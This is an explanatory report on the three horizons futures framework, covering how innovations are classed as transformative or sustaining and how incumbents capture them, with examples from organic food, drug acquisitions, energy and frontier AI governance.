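# How established systems absorb transformative innovations: the three horizons framework applied to AI

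## The three horizons framework

The three horizons framework is a method from futures studies, the field that develops ways of thinking about the long term. It describes change in a society, an industry or a public service as the interaction of three patterns: the system that dominates now, the system that may one day replace it, and the experiments, products and reforms that arise between the two. Facilitators mostly use it in workshops, where a group places what it knows on a chart with three lines and discusses the result. Much of the discussion is about the innovations in the middle. Practitioners call an innovation transformative, or H2+, if it helps the new system emerge, and sustaining, or H2−, if the present system absorbs it and lasts longer as a result.

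### The diagram

The horizontal axis shows time, from the present on the left to the future on the right. The vertical axis shows prevalence. In *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016), prevalence means the extent to which a pattern dominates the matter under discussion. A pattern can be the way an organisation works, a use of technology or a set of values. The vertical axis has no units, so only the relative heights of the lines matter.

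The first horizon (H1) is business as usual. Its line starts high and falls because participants start by assuming that the present system is losing its fit with changing conditions, which the chart doesn't test. The third horizon (H3) is the successor that people hope for or see emerging, and its line starts near the bottom and ends on top. The second horizon (H2) covers innovations and transitional activities, and its line rises in the middle of the chart and then falls.

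*Three Horizons Model*, a toolkit from Public Health Wales, uses portable music as an example. The compact disc was H1, the MiniDisc and the iPod were H2, and streaming services such as Spotify are H3, until Spotify becomes the next H1. The toolkit calls the MiniDisc sustaining because it changed little and the iPod transformative because it led to fully digital music, but these labels rely on hindsight that nobody had when the devices were new.

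All three horizons are present at every point along the chart's time axis, so they do not correspond to the short, medium and long term. At the left edge, H3 is low but not absent. Practitioners call its early examples "pockets of the future in the present", such as an island that has switched entirely to clean energy or a town district whose residents live without cars. Some of H1 also survives at the right edge.

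Writers on the framework have not settled what the vertical axis measures. Hodgson and Sharpe (2007), in *Deepening Futures with System Structure*, label it "strategic fit", meaning how well a system suits its environment. *Three Horizons*, a tutorial from H3Uni, a teaching organisation that Hodgson founded, lists "viability", "prevalence" and "strategic fit" as possible labels. A widely used system may suit its environment badly, in which case its line would be high on a chart of prevalence and low on a chart of strategic fit. Prevalence is the better measure for studying what happens to innovations, because it can show a system that still dominates after losing its fit.

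H3Uni admits that the smooth handover from H1 to H3 is an ideal form, and its tutors also draw messier versions. H1 may collapse before anything is ready to replace it, as in cities that relied entirely on steel or textiles. Investors may put large sums into H2 because they believe in an H3 vision, then lose much of the money, as they did in the dotcom bust. Or H1 may extend its own life by absorbing successive waves of innovation, which practitioners call capture.

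### Where it came from

This version of the framework dates from a British government project on transport. In 2006 the Foresight programme of the Office of Science and Technology was looking fifty years ahead, but even major technology roadmaps reached only fifteen or twenty. Sharpe and Hodgson therefore used three horizons in *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures Technology Forward Look*, each with its own standard of evidence. For the first decade or so, they relied on what experts already knew how to build or extend. Out to about twenty-five years, they relied on peer-reviewed research. Beyond that, they required only that a vision be plausible and relevant and not arbitrarily contradict present knowledge. Their chart ran from 2005 to 2055, with "technology utilisation" on the vertical axis. Curry, Hodgson and colleagues (2006) wrote the scenarios for the same project in *Intelligent Infrastructure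 Futures*.

In that first chart, the horizons were still partly spans of years. A year later, Hodgson and Sharpe described them as three orientations to the future, which differ in the actions people take and the bets they place. The dates have mattered less since then. H3Uni teaches that the three horizons may cover ten years in one field and fifty in another.

Future Stewards, which now maintains the framework under Sharpe's leadership, names the people who developed it further. Andrew Curry and Hodgson reviewed its development in a 2008 paper. Graham Leicester, who founded the International Futures Forum, developed it with Hodgson and Andrew Lyon and took it into Scottish schools. Many practitioners learned it from Sharpe's book, *Three Horizons: The Patterning of Hope*. The corporate growth model of the same name is an earlier and different tool. McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas*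 presents that model as a way for companies to manage present businesses while preparing future ones.

### A mapping session

The basic session in H3Uni's *Three Horizons Mapping*, a guide for facilitators, takes ninety minutes to two hours. It requires a large chart, sticky notes and about six people, and larger groups need a bigger chart. The group agrees on a subject and on how far ahead to look. Sharpe and colleagues then describe five steps, using the example of a Scottish local authority that was preparing for the Curriculum for Excellence. The new curriculum was meant to differ radically from earlier ones, and the authority had to plan for it while still teaching children.

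Participants first examine present concerns by asking where the current system is under strain, and a good facilitator will also ask what holds it in place. In the Scottish case, adaptive teaching software and digital delivery offered many new ways to plan an individual path for each pupil. To use them, the authority would have to rethink the roles of the teacher, the classroom and the school from the beginning.

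Participants next describe their aspirations for H3. The Scottish group wanted closer links between school and home, teachers who were themselves learners, and children who took more responsibility for their own learning. This step usually merges with the third, in which participants look for places where somebody already does what they hope for. The Scottish group looked at practice in its own area and at school systems abroad. H3Uni advises facilitators to ask of every hope whether anybody is trying to bring it about, so that the third horizon doesn't become a list of wishes.

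The fourth step maps the innovations already under way in H2. Only things real actors are already doing may go on the chart, so the facilitator leaves out visions, trends and ideas someone has just had. The Scottish group found many newcomers, from inside and outside the education system, who were introducing digital platforms such as massive open online courses. As each innovation comes up, the facilitator tries to judge whether it is H2+ or H2− and places it accordingly. Sharpe and colleagues thought the outcome was not yet clear for many of the platforms.

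Last, the group asks which features of the old system the new one should keep, because any real system contains much that its successor will need. In the experience of Sharpe and colleagues, people discussing change easily polarise and treat the status quo as all bad and the desired future as all good.

H3Uni closes the session with a story. Someone stands in front of the chart, imagines that H3 has arrived, and tells the others how it happened. To take the pressure off, the facilitator may ask for only "the plot of a B-movie". The group decides what to do in a second session.

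### Why the second horizon comes last

Facilitators take the horizons in the order H1, H3, H2, and Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026) still teaches it that way. The reason, according to H3Uni, is that nobody can distinguish a transformative innovation from a sustaining one without a third horizon. For example, a group that hasn't yet said what kind of schooling it wants can only compare the online courses with the schooling it has, on price and quality. Once the group has described a future in which pupils direct their own learning, it can ask whether the courses lead there or merely deliver the old lessons on a screen.

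The order also helps people imagine a different future. An essay on The Good Men Project describes an exercise that the think tank Demos ran in the early 2000s in Nairn, a town in the Scottish Highlands. Demos used an open discussion format without first holding a session to immerse people in the future. Participants concluded that in 2020 the town would need a dual carriageway all the way to Inverness. The road may have been a reasonable proposal, but it was an answer from within the present system. According to the essay, two other workshop methods, Robert Jungk's and Future Search, follow the same sequence of discontent, better future and bridge.

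If an innovation counts as transformative only in relation to some H3, two groups with different hopes may classify the same innovation differently, even when both follow the method correctly. Sharpe and colleagues accept this drawback. They expect the chart to include many contested views of the future, and they hold that no view of an innovation is right in advance.

### Three outlooks, and the incumbents

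Each horizon also represents an outlook that people bring to a discussion. The manager (H1) keeps things running. The entrepreneur (H2) sees an opportunity and wants to take it before it passes. The visionary (H3) works towards an imagined future, whether or not the timing is good.

Managers, entrepreneurs and visionaries tend not to think much of each other. In phrases that Sharpe and colleagues collected from real sessions, managers call the visionary "fanciful and irrelevant", entrepreneurs call managers "slow-moving dinosaurs", and visionaries complain that entrepreneurs "are misusing our vision". Facilitators try to loosen these attitudes until people can use all three outlooks in turn. Managers may then see some hope of renewal in the visionary, and visionaries may notice that managers have skills and resources the new system will need. In an inquiry into the future of rural communities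 in Britain and Ireland, commissioners who had been typecast in one horizon volunteered ideas from the others, and many earlier disagreements dissolved.

Better conversation does not remove differences of power. An incumbent is an organisation or state body whose position depends on the present system. Sharpe and colleagues point out that incumbents often have privileged access to government and that powerful companies can buy up or suppress innovations that threaten them. A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can be an incumbent even if it is young, because it may depend heavily on how the industry works now. Such a company makes many of its commitments about danger in its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it promises.

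AI was among the framework's examples from the start. Sharpe and Hodgson explained what an H3 vision is using the "singularity", the idea that within fifty years people would invent smarter-than-human intelligence and so cause a break in history. They took no position on whether it would happen, but were interested that knowledgeable people believed it and let the belief direct their work and that of their organisations. A company can therefore hold a visionary's picture of the future while having an incumbent's stake in the present, and the chart cannot show which of the two governs its decisions.

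### What kind of knowledge this is

Sharpe and colleagues write as practitioners who had used the framework in about 180 situations and trained 135 people in it. Their article was peer reviewed, but it reports their experience, and they say that they do not intend to test the framework's effectiveness or present evidence of its value. They concede that some readers may call the paper no more than a "practice note". Borrowing Aristotle's terms, they describe their knowledge as *techne*, or know-how, and *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to use it well, as distinct from *episteme*, the systematic knowledge that researchers build up and then apply.

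The disclaimer is important because the people who report that the framework helps also developed it and teach it. They mostly report that participants found the conversation useful, which is believable, and 180 uses are enough to learn which questions get a group talking. But a reader cannot tell whether the groups sorted innovations better than chance, because the paper does not tally the innovations that participants marked H2+ or H2− or check later what became of them. It also does not compare these groups with others that used a different method or none. Sharpe and colleagues offer their conclusions as propositions for others to examine, and suggest doing so through critical action research and comparative case studies.

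## What makes an innovation transformative or sustaining

An innovation can prolong the present system (H2−), help a successor emerge (H2+), do both, or do neither. Most writers on the framework nevertheless treat H2+ and H2− as separate categories, and they disagree about what belongs in each.

### Conflicting definitions

Sharpe and colleagues explain the labels H2+ and H2− three times in one article. In the first explanation, which introduces the second horizon, H2+ innovations "will help extend the H1 systems and facilitate the emergence of H3 systems", while H2− innovations go back into H1 and contribute only marginal change. Many other innovations fail and get no label. In the second, a chart caption, innovations either sink back into H1 or go on to make room for H3. In the third, a later passage on managing transitions, H2+ innovations lead on to H3 and H2− innovations may "prop up"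 H1. Extending H1 is therefore expected of an H2+ innovation in the first explanation but is a sign of H2− in the third.

The words about extending H1 may be a slip, since the rest of the article doesn't build on them, but what they describe can happen. A marginal change also doesn't necessarily prop up H1, because an innovation that changes very little may not affect how long H1 lasts.

Louisa Petchey, who wrote the Public Health Wales toolkit, calls H2− innovations "sticking plasters" that either prop up a failing H1 or disappear into it and lose their power to change anything. She adds that even great ideas can become H2− if people don't treat them the right way, so the label can change after the innovation appears. Without giving counts, NPC's *The Three Horizons Framework*, a guide for charities, says that most innovations only prolong existing systems, and Zapnito's *Three Horizons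 Thinking* says that only a few pave the way for a radically different future.

The signs used for the two kinds of innovation also vary. In an entry for an online wiki of research methods, Hannah Metke uses H2+ for sustaining innovations and H2− for transformative ones. This is almost certainly a mistake, because a table in the same entry has the plus sign for innovations that people harness and the minus sign for those that the old system captures.

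### Four readings of the label

The labels "transformative" and "sustaining" are hard to apply partly because they can describe four things: the innovator's intent, the innovation itself, its effects, or the role it plays once other people adopt it.

The newsletter Squishy defines the labels by intention. An experiment is H2− if it is meant to extend H1 with ideas from H3, and H2+ if it is meant to shift the world towards the values of H3. Intention is convenient because people can ask about it when a project starts, but it is a poor guide to results. A family that installs solar panels only to cut its bills may still weaken the companies that sell it power. Transport engineers who want lower emissions may build a more efficient road system, which people then use more. Petchey labels the MiniDisc and the iPod without mentioning what their makers wanted, and her labels would hold even if both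 companies had wanted the same thing.

Other writers treat the label as a property of the innovation. NPC labels innovations H2− if they make industrial farming more efficient while further damaging ecosystems, and labels sustainable methods that support biodiversity H2+. If this is right, someone who knows enough about an innovation can classify it without knowing who will use it.

Solar panels are a difficult case for the view that an innovation's own properties make it transformative or sustaining. In 2016 Sharpe and colleagues saw the panels' potential to revolutionize energy. Households could become producers, which would encourage new kinds of storage and local generation, and the large energy companies would lose their dominance of the market. But the companies might also take control of the technology, so the same panel could lead to either outcome, depending partly on who had more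 influence over regulation. One could rescue the view by describing the innovation more fully, say as a panel that a household owns together with a right to sell the surplus electricity. But that description includes the decisions of regulators and energy companies, which are not properties of the panel.

The effect reading classifies an innovation by what it does to H1 and H3, regardless of motives. Participants in the British Foresight project on transport concluded that the existing system would need more and more infrastructure to keep up with demand, and that increased travel was generally wiping out efficiency gains. Faster, more efficient transport would relieve some problems in the short term but raise demand and emissions in the longer term. Sharpe and colleagues therefore count it as H2−, even though each improvement may have worked as intended. The participants were forecasting,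 as any group must when it judges an innovation by its future effects. For this reason, Capita tells groups to use the conditional when they describe what might bridge the first and third horizons.

The last reading, role, concerns how others take up an innovation. The Foresight participants expected a better result where planners linked transport services to new urban design and to walking and cycling. An app that coordinates buses and trains could support such planning in one city and help another city delay any change to its roads. This reading is closest to Petchey's remark about great ideas and to Sharpe and colleagues' statement that the designation is "not absolute but something that can be explored".

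How people take up an innovation (its role) affects what happens to H1 and H3 (its effect). The distinction between transformative and sustaining innovations matters because of the effect, but observers can see the role earlier. The intentions behind an innovation and its properties are evidence about both.

Petchey calls the MiniDisc sustaining because it changed little. That is different from keeping the compact disc in use, which she doesn't claim it did. Judged by its effects, the MiniDisc was probably neither sustaining nor transformative, so classifying innovations by their effects still needs some revision.

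### Two effects

A single label combines two separate facts, so measuring each one is clearer. The following formulation is this report's own and does not come from the framework's literature.

The prolonging effect is the expected remaining life of H1 with the innovation, minus its expected remaining life without it. The opening effect is the chance that H3 comes about with the innovation, minus the chance without it. Either effect can be negative. Because almost anything may happen eventually, a group should fix a period before estimating the chance of H3.

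As an example with invented figures, suppose H1 is a power supply run by a few large companies, and H3 is one in which households and towns make and store most of their own electricity. Without any of the innovations below, H1 would last another 20 years on average, and H3 would have a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years.

| Innovation | Expected life of H1 | Prolonging effect | Chance of H3 | Opening effect |
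|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | | 30% | |
| Company solar farms | 28 years | +8 years | 25% | −5 points |
| Right to sell power to neighbours | 17 years | −3 years | 45% | +15 points |
| Home batteries leased by the companies | 26 years | +6 years | 45% | +15 points |

The solar farms are H2− because they cut the companies' costs, and cheap power from the grid gives households less reason to buy their own panels. The right to sell power to neighbours is H2+ because it gives households an income that the companies don't control. The leased batteries have both effects. They bring the companies new revenue and spare them the cost of some power stations, but they also get households used to storing electricity. H1 can last six years longer and still be more likely to give way to H3 in the end, because the chance of H3 covers the whole fifty years.

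The batteries fit Sharpe and colleagues' puzzling statement that H2+ innovations both extend H1 and help H3 emerge. A milder example came up in the inquiry into rural communities in Britain and Ireland. Participants noticed that owners of large estates were starting to produce wind and water power and collecting rich subsidies for it. Such a scheme may advance clean energy while also strengthening an old pattern of land ownership.

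An innovation that neither transforms nor sustains the established system, like the MiniDisc, does not fit on a chart with only H2+ and H2−. A group that has to choose will tend to call it H2−, which may partly explain why that category looks so large.

Both quantities depend on what would have happened without the innovation, which nobody can observe. If another firm would have launched the same battery a year later, the first firm's battery has small effects, however many it sells. Innovations also depend on one another. In *Disruption and low-carbon system transformation*, Frank Geels, who studies technological transitions at the University of Manchester, argues that renewables need storage, smarter grids and new tariffs before they can transform the electricity system. The opening effect of solar panels may therefore be small without batteries and large with them, so adding up the effects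 of individual innovations doesn't give their combined effect.

### Why practitioners want both kinds

Practitioners say that people who want H3 should support sustaining innovations as well as transformative (H2+) ones. In its guide to action planning, H3Uni has teams fill in one box with sustaining innovations that "keep the lights on" and another with transformative ones, and tells them that they need both. Sharpe and colleagues compare the problem to that of a business, which will eventually fail unless it both runs its present operations well and invests in future revenue.

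A project for elderly patients in Fife, Scotland, shows why sustaining innovations are still useful while a transformative one is small. In 2001 the local health service could not cope with winter pressures, and a group of practitioners began to design a different kind of care that started from what mattered to each patient. By NPC's account, they had worked with only six people after a year and with more than 30,000 within six years. Everyone else who fell ill during that first year needed the old service, so improvements to it were worth having. NPC wrote its guide with support from the International Futures Forum, so this account comes from supporters of the framework, but the point about the first year doesn't depend on the project's later success.

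The trade-off can be calculated from the invented figures. Let *V* be the value of reaching H3, and let *h* be the harm H1 does in each extra year, in the same units. If timing makes no other difference, the leased batteries are worth having when 0.15*V* is greater than 6*h*, that is, when H3 is worth more than 40 times a year's harm from H1. The solar farms are a loss on both counts. But suppose an extra year of H1 does an amount of good *b*, because the alternative is a year of power cuts. The solar farms are then worth having when 8*b* is greater than 0.05*V*, that is, when *b* is more than 1/160 of *V*. A person who wants H3 can therefore support an H2− innovation without contradicting themselves.

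Extra years may also help H3. Metke reports an argument by Ioan Fazey and Graham Leicester that extending the present system can gain time, as long as people still intend to transform it. H3Uni warns that sustaining innovation can threaten that intention, because it is usually easier for a team to deliver and can easily displace longer-term aims. H3Uni suggests starting with small actions towards H3, "acorns" rather than "oak trees", and checking whether the team could modify any of its sustaining innovations to make them transformative. In the example, a regulator might let households keep control of the batteries they lease.

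### Christensen's "sustaining innovation"

"Sustaining innovation" has an older meaning in management research that is easy to confuse with its meaning in the three horizons framework. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) applies the term to anything that makes a good product better in the eyes of a company's existing customers, such as a fifth blade on a razor or a clearer television picture. The improvement can be small or a major breakthrough. A disruptive innovation starts with customers whom established companies neglect or who had not bought such a product before, and moves into the main market as its quality rises. Personal photocopiers started this way in the late 1970s, when new firms offered them to school librarians and other small customers who could not afford Xerox's machines.

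Christensen's theory is about which companies win, and it doesn't assume that the system around them is failing. He and his co-authors advise established companies to keep investing in sustaining innovations for their core customers. Leicester (2020), in *Transformative Innovation*, instead uses "sustaining innovation" to mean a temporary fix that makes failing structures cheaper, faster, safer or more efficient. He also distinguishes disruption from transformation. In his view, most disruptive initiatives have only a short-term impact or end up helping to sustain the existing system.

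The role of success also differs between disruption theory and the three horizons framework. According to Christensen and colleagues, a company can follow a disruptive path and still fail, as many internet retailers did after the late 1990s. A failed innovation has no opening effect unless somebody learns from it or builds on it, so a radical design alone does not make it H2+.

An innovation can be sustaining in Christensen's sense but transformative in the three horizons framework. Geels observes that electric vehicles, wind turbines and LED lights are sustaining in Christensen's sense because they meet existing performance standards with lower carbon emissions. A low-carbon system may still need all of them. Geels also argues that an established system can take in an innovation as an add-on or a replacement part and set off a cascade of further innovations, and that many gradual changes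 in succession can transform a system. An H2+ innovation may therefore look modest.

Christensen does agree with the practitioners that the label is relative. The internet was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, because it let them earn more from their existing business model, but it was disruptive for shops. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, conclude from such cases that no innovation is inherently disruptive. They define the label relative to a company's business model, whereas the practitioners define H2+ and H2− relative to a future that somebody wants.

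### Which third horizon?

Petchey includes a role play about transport in an imaginary city. The innovator wants to replace petrol cars with electric ones and promises "a truly green city". The visionary answers that electric cars still cause traffic jams, and wants public transport, walking and cycling instead. The visionary also argues that building charging stations would use up time and money on infrastructure that will soon be out of date. The manager points out that people in Wales make 85% of their journeys by car, and intends to spend the budget on repairing potholes.

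The innovator and the visionary could agree on every forecast about electric cars and still label the cars differently. Electric cars have a large opening effect if H3 is clean car travel, but the effect may be zero or negative if H3 is a city with few cars. The prolonging effect also depends on how they describe H1, because electric cars shorten the life of the petrol car and may lengthen that of the car-dominated city. To label an innovation, a group therefore has to specify both the system it wants to leave and the one it wants to reach.

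For AI, let H1 be the present competition among frontier AI companies to build more capable models and among states to lead in the technology. Companies make most of the decisions about what to train and when to release it, knowing that a rival may move first. People disagree about whether this system is losing its fit, as the framework assumes. Those who want to replace it have different hopes, two of which differ enough to make a useful test.

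One future is AI under binding public control. Public bodies have the legal power to inspect a model, set conditions on it, and stop its training or release. Companies can't opt out, and states accept limits on their own AI race. The other future is company-led AI with strong safety practices. Companies still decide what to build, but they test their models thoroughly, share what they learn about dangers, and hold a model back when its safeguards are inadequate, even if a competitor gains from the delay.

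Suppose several companies publish safety frameworks and keep to them under pressure. If the desired future is company-led, this clearly helps open the way to it. If the desired future is public control, the effect depends on what legislators do next. They may copy the companies' promises into law, or they may decide a law is unnecessary because the companies are behaving well. If the companies publish the frameworks but go on making decisions as before, public confidence may prolong H1 without bringing either future closer.

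A supporter of public control could object that the company-led future is not a third horizon, since the same companies remain in charge and H3Uni describes H3 as radically different from H1. A supporter of the company-led future could reply that the danger comes from the race, and that an industry whose members reliably stop when they should would be a different system, whoever owned it. The framework can't settle this, because the first side thinks the central feature of H1 is who makes the decisions, and the second thinks it is the pressure they are under.

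## What capture is and how it happens

Capture is the process by which incumbents adopt an innovation in a form that serves the present system and can no longer change it. British organic food is a well-studied example. The early organic movement wanted to change how people farmed, traded and ate. Supermarkets adopted the farming method and made organic produce available almost everywhere, but they distributed it through the same depots and lorries as the rest of their stock.

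Capture requires an earlier version of an innovation that could have changed the system and a later version that can't. The earlier version would have had a clear opening effect if people had adopted it widely, while the later one has little or none and prolongs the first horizon. An innovation can also be sustaining (H2−) without having been captured. For example, a power company that builds a solar farm to cut its own costs hasn't captured anything, because the solar farm never threatened the company.

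Under this definition, capture does not depend on anyone's motives. A supermarket buyer may admire organic farming and still drop the parts her employer cannot use.

### Capture and similar processes

H3Uni teaches that the present system keeps its dominance either by "crushing" innovations or by "co-opting" them. Only co-opting is capture, because crushing suppresses the innovation and leaves nobody with a version of it to use. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, a drug company with a monopoly on a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it.

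The word "co-opting" can mislead, because the sociologist Philip Selznick used "co-optation" more narrowly in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat. His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to develop a poor river basin. The agency gave the region's agricultural colleges and their allies among the farm organisations a say in its farm programme. It gained local support, and they gained influence over its policies, including how much land around the reservoirs it kept in public ownership. The people it absorbed already had power in the region and brought no innovation for it to reduce.

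Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate, and it is a frequent worry in AI policy too. In 2010 the inspector general of the US Interior Department reported that federal inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from oil and gas companies whose offshore platforms they inspected. This differs from capture in the three horizons framework because the companies were not adopting or altering a new idea.

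Some innovations go mainstream without losing anything important. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. The belt in a cheap hatchback does the same job as Volvo's did. The seat belt left the car-dominated transport system in place, but it could never have changed that system.

A company can falsely advertise a virtue without adopting any of the practices behind it. Volkswagen sold "clean diesel" cars in the United States until 2015, when regulators revealed that the cars' software switched the emission controls fully on only during laboratory tests. A supermarket's organic label, by contrast, is normally true, so checking an incumbent's claims is a poor way to detect capture.

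### Counting killed innovations

Suppression is easier to count than capture because a suppressed project stops. Cunningham and colleagues tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about twenty-five years, including after projects changed owners. They called an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class that worked by the same mechanism. Such a buyer has a reason to stop the new drug because it would take sales from the buyer's own.

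Buyers did stop overlapping projects more often. After statistical adjustment, 13.4% of overlapping projects showed development activity in a given year, compared with 17.5% of other acquired projects. To turn this gap into a share of deals, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that some buyers of overlapping projects always kill them and that the rest develop them at the normal rate. If *n* is the share of killers, then

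13.4% = *n* × 0 + (1 − *n*) × 17.5%

and *n* is 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions made up 23.4% of 22.7%, or 5.3%, of the total. If the normal rate is instead 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody acquired, the answer is 7.4%. The two figures correspond to 46 and 63 deals a year. Cunningham and colleagues regard them as conservative, because some killers may let a project run for a while before ending it.

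Other findings fit the same explanation. The gap was concentrated among buyers that faced few competitors or had years left on their own patent. Overlapping deals clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the US competition authorities. But the conclusions about motive are inferences from outcomes, and the study covers a single industry in which projects are unusually easy to track.

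Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether buyers had absorbed anything useful from the projects they shut down, which would have looked more like capture. The buyers seem to have absorbed very little. The drugs they started after a deal were no more chemically similar to the acquired drug than their earlier drugs were. Only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who moved produced about 30% fewer patents over the next five years.

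A similar count would miss captured innovations because they stay on the market and may sell well. The drug count also doesn't measure how many of the remaining deals were captures. Buyers may have fully developed some of those drugs and dropped others because they didn't work.

### Translation

People who adopt an innovation rework it, stressing some elements and dropping others. Sociologists call this translation. In *Trojan horses in System Innovation*, a conference draft that draws on his doctoral research into Dutch traffic management, Pel (2012) treats an innovation's history as a sequence of translations. Somebody launches the innovation with a particular idea of what is wrong with the system. Others, who each understand the system differently, embrace, modify or resist it. The researcher records how the innovation changes as it passes from one to the next.

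Translation is much broader than capture. A town that copies another town's bus lanes has to fit them to its own streets, and may lose nothing by doing so. But Pel argues that translation often favours incumbents because of what he calls the paradox of acceptable novelty. An innovation must be radical enough to change the system but shallow enough for people inside it to accept. They may refuse an innovation that makes their skills worthless or disrupts their routines, so its supporters are under pressure to remove the parts that do. Pel cites several studies in which incumbents captured, domesticated or diluted a new idea, and then mixed it with their old policy aims.

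Incumbents can translate a concept as well as a product. *Beyond instrumentalism* (Wittmayer, de Geus and colleagues, 2020) reviews 37 articles on social innovation in energy, which includes energy cooperatives and neighbourhood-run heating systems. Many such projects grew out of communities and political movements that wanted more control over their own affairs, but policymakers have mostly used social innovation to pursue goals they already had, such as lower emissions or public acceptance of new technology. Such a policy may, for example, help poor households with their heating bills without changing the arrangements that leave them needing help.

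Wittmayer and colleagues accept that governments, under pressure to act on the climate and keep the grid stable, will treat some social innovations as tools. But they criticize policymakers for adopting the idea of social innovation so narrowly that it falls short even as a tool.

### Organic food and eco-housing, step by step

Adrian Smith (2007), in *Translating sustainabilities between green niches and socio-technical regimes*, studied this translation in British organic food and eco-housing. In this literature, a niche is a small setting, partly protected from the ordinary market, where enthusiasts can try things out. A regime is the established way of doing the same job. The organic case shows how an innovation can pass from a niche to a regime in five steps.

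Food scares in the 1980s and 1990s, above all BSE ("mad cow disease"), had made British shoppers worry about how farmers produced their food, which was a problem for the incumbent supermarkets. To ease it, the supermarkets selected certified organic growing, which could reassure shoppers without changing where they shopped. The organic movement also offered farm shops and home-delivered vegetable boxes, but these would have drawn customers away from the supermarkets.

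Translation came next. According to Pel's summary of Smith's findings, people who wanted to bring a radical innovation into the mainstream had to smooth its "rough edges" so that it would "slot in" among formal rules and institutions. Supermarkets wanted large volumes of organic vegetables in regular sizes all year round, which meant importing many of them. The supermarkets also supplied money, mainly through orders, while governments gave grants to farmers who converted to organic methods.

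Standards and contracts then fixed the reduced version in place. The European Community's 1991 organic regulation specified how farmers must grow crops labelled organic, but it set no limits on farm size, the distance crops travelled or the market power of shops. The United States had a national standard in force by 2002. Large food companies there bought organic brands, often without putting their own names on the packets, and introduced organic versions of their existing products.

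The steps do not always come in this order. British organic growers published their own standards in the 1960s, well before supermarkets took much interest. The growers needed a way to show that their food was genuine, but the standards also defined the part of their work that supermarkets would later find easiest to adopt. Smith found that translation also runs from the mainstream to the niche. For instance, a grower who wants a supermarket contract may have to specialise in a few crops.

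Seyfang and Smith (2007) see a qualitative difference between a community-supported organic box scheme and a supermarket's organic range. Members of a box scheme buy directly from a grower, accept what is in season and keep more of their money in the local economy. Supermarkets sell food grown by similar methods but leave out this relationship between customer and grower.

Eco-housing went through only part of this process. Smith's *Governance lessons from green niches* traces it to the alternative technology movement of the 1970s, whose members had radical views on how people should develop technology, what forms it should take and what social goals it should serve. Mainstream builders and regulators adopted some of the techniques, such as better insulation, but left out most of the social goals. Much of the pioneers' work was simply rejected, as the large housebuilders ignored many of their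 lessons entirely. Smith found that translation can fail despite committed people's efforts if the wider system does not support it.

Organic food may have been easier to capture because its parts can be separated. A supermarket can stock organic carrots next to ordinary ones and change nothing else, whereas a company that builds hundreds of similar houses cannot so easily add one that its future residents will design and help to run. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that capture is easiest when an innovation has one useful part that works without the rest.

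### Capture and extension

Incumbents may capture one innovation after another, a pattern H3Uni calls "capture and extension". Meanwhile, H3 stays at the margins until some deeper change occurs, because it is too different from H1 to fit into the mainstream.

H3Uni's example is the 2008 financial crisis. Many people called for fundamental reform, but governments and central banks made only minor adjustments, such as regulatory reform and quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds with newly created money. New currencies and financial structures remained marginal. H3Uni gives this account in a few lines, without evidence, and concludes that the underlying problem leads "inevitably" to further crises and fixes.

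Quantitative easing is a poor example of capture. It may well have prolonged the system, but the people who wanted a different kind of finance had not proposed it as a way to get there, so central banks had no proposal of theirs to water down. Regulatory reform is a better example. International regulators raised the minimum equity (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) that banks must hold from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5%. Some economists wanted 20 to 30% of total assets, so that shareholders would bear almost any loss and taxpayers would rarely have to. The reform could be read as shrinking the idea of more equity until banks could carry on much as before, or as a modest improvement by regulators who never promised anything else. H3Uni's account is too brief to settle which reading is right.

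*Archetypes of System Transition and Transformation* (Fazey and Leicester, 2022), which Metke summarises, treats capture and extension as one of several patterns and stresses that they can combine. Repeated capture could use up the resources a successor needs, and so lead to a worse breakdown than the one it postponed. Fazey and Leicester recommend keeping a range of alternatives alive. In finance, that would mean supporting some of the marginal structures even while the banks appear healthy.

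### Captured or merely modest?

Omission alone doesn't prove capture, because every adopter leaves something out. If it did, a critic could call any reform captured, and no evidence could count against the charge. Resemblance to the old system proves little either. Pel retells how Thomas Edison made electric lighting look like the gas lighting that people already knew. This helped him avoid the resistance that an openly revolutionary system would have met, and electric light went on to replace gas. Writing about organic food in *Green niches in sustainable development*, Smith argues that a niche is more likely to influence the mainstream if it is somewhat compatible with it.

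Better evidence of capture starts with what people wrote and built before the incumbent became involved. A manifesto, a pilot project or an early draft of a law can show that the innovation once had a larger purpose and some means of achieving it. A reform that was only ever meant to cut costs, and does so, is modest but has not been captured.

Which elements adopters leave out matters more than how many. Adopters of a modest reform leave out what is expensive or difficult, while incumbents who capture a reform leave out what threatens them, including things that are cheap and already work elsewhere. Organic box schemes, for example, show that direct sales were workable, though not that a supermarket could have organised them for millions of customers. Researchers could test for capture by borrowing the logic of the drug study. They would break many innovations into elements, mark in advance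 which ones would reduce the adopter's income or control, and count how often adopters dropped each kind. If adopters dropped the threatening elements no more often than harmless ones of similar cost, the claim of capture would be hard to support.

Later events also help distinguish capture from modest reform. A modest reform leaves room for the next one. After a capture, incumbents may use the reduced version as a reason to refuse the full version, or customers and funding may drift away from the people who still offer the full version. For example, it would support the charge of capture if box schemes shrank in towns where supermarkets began to stock organic food, but not in similar towns where supermarkets didn't. If the schemes grew because supermarkets had given people a taste for organic food, that would count against the charge.

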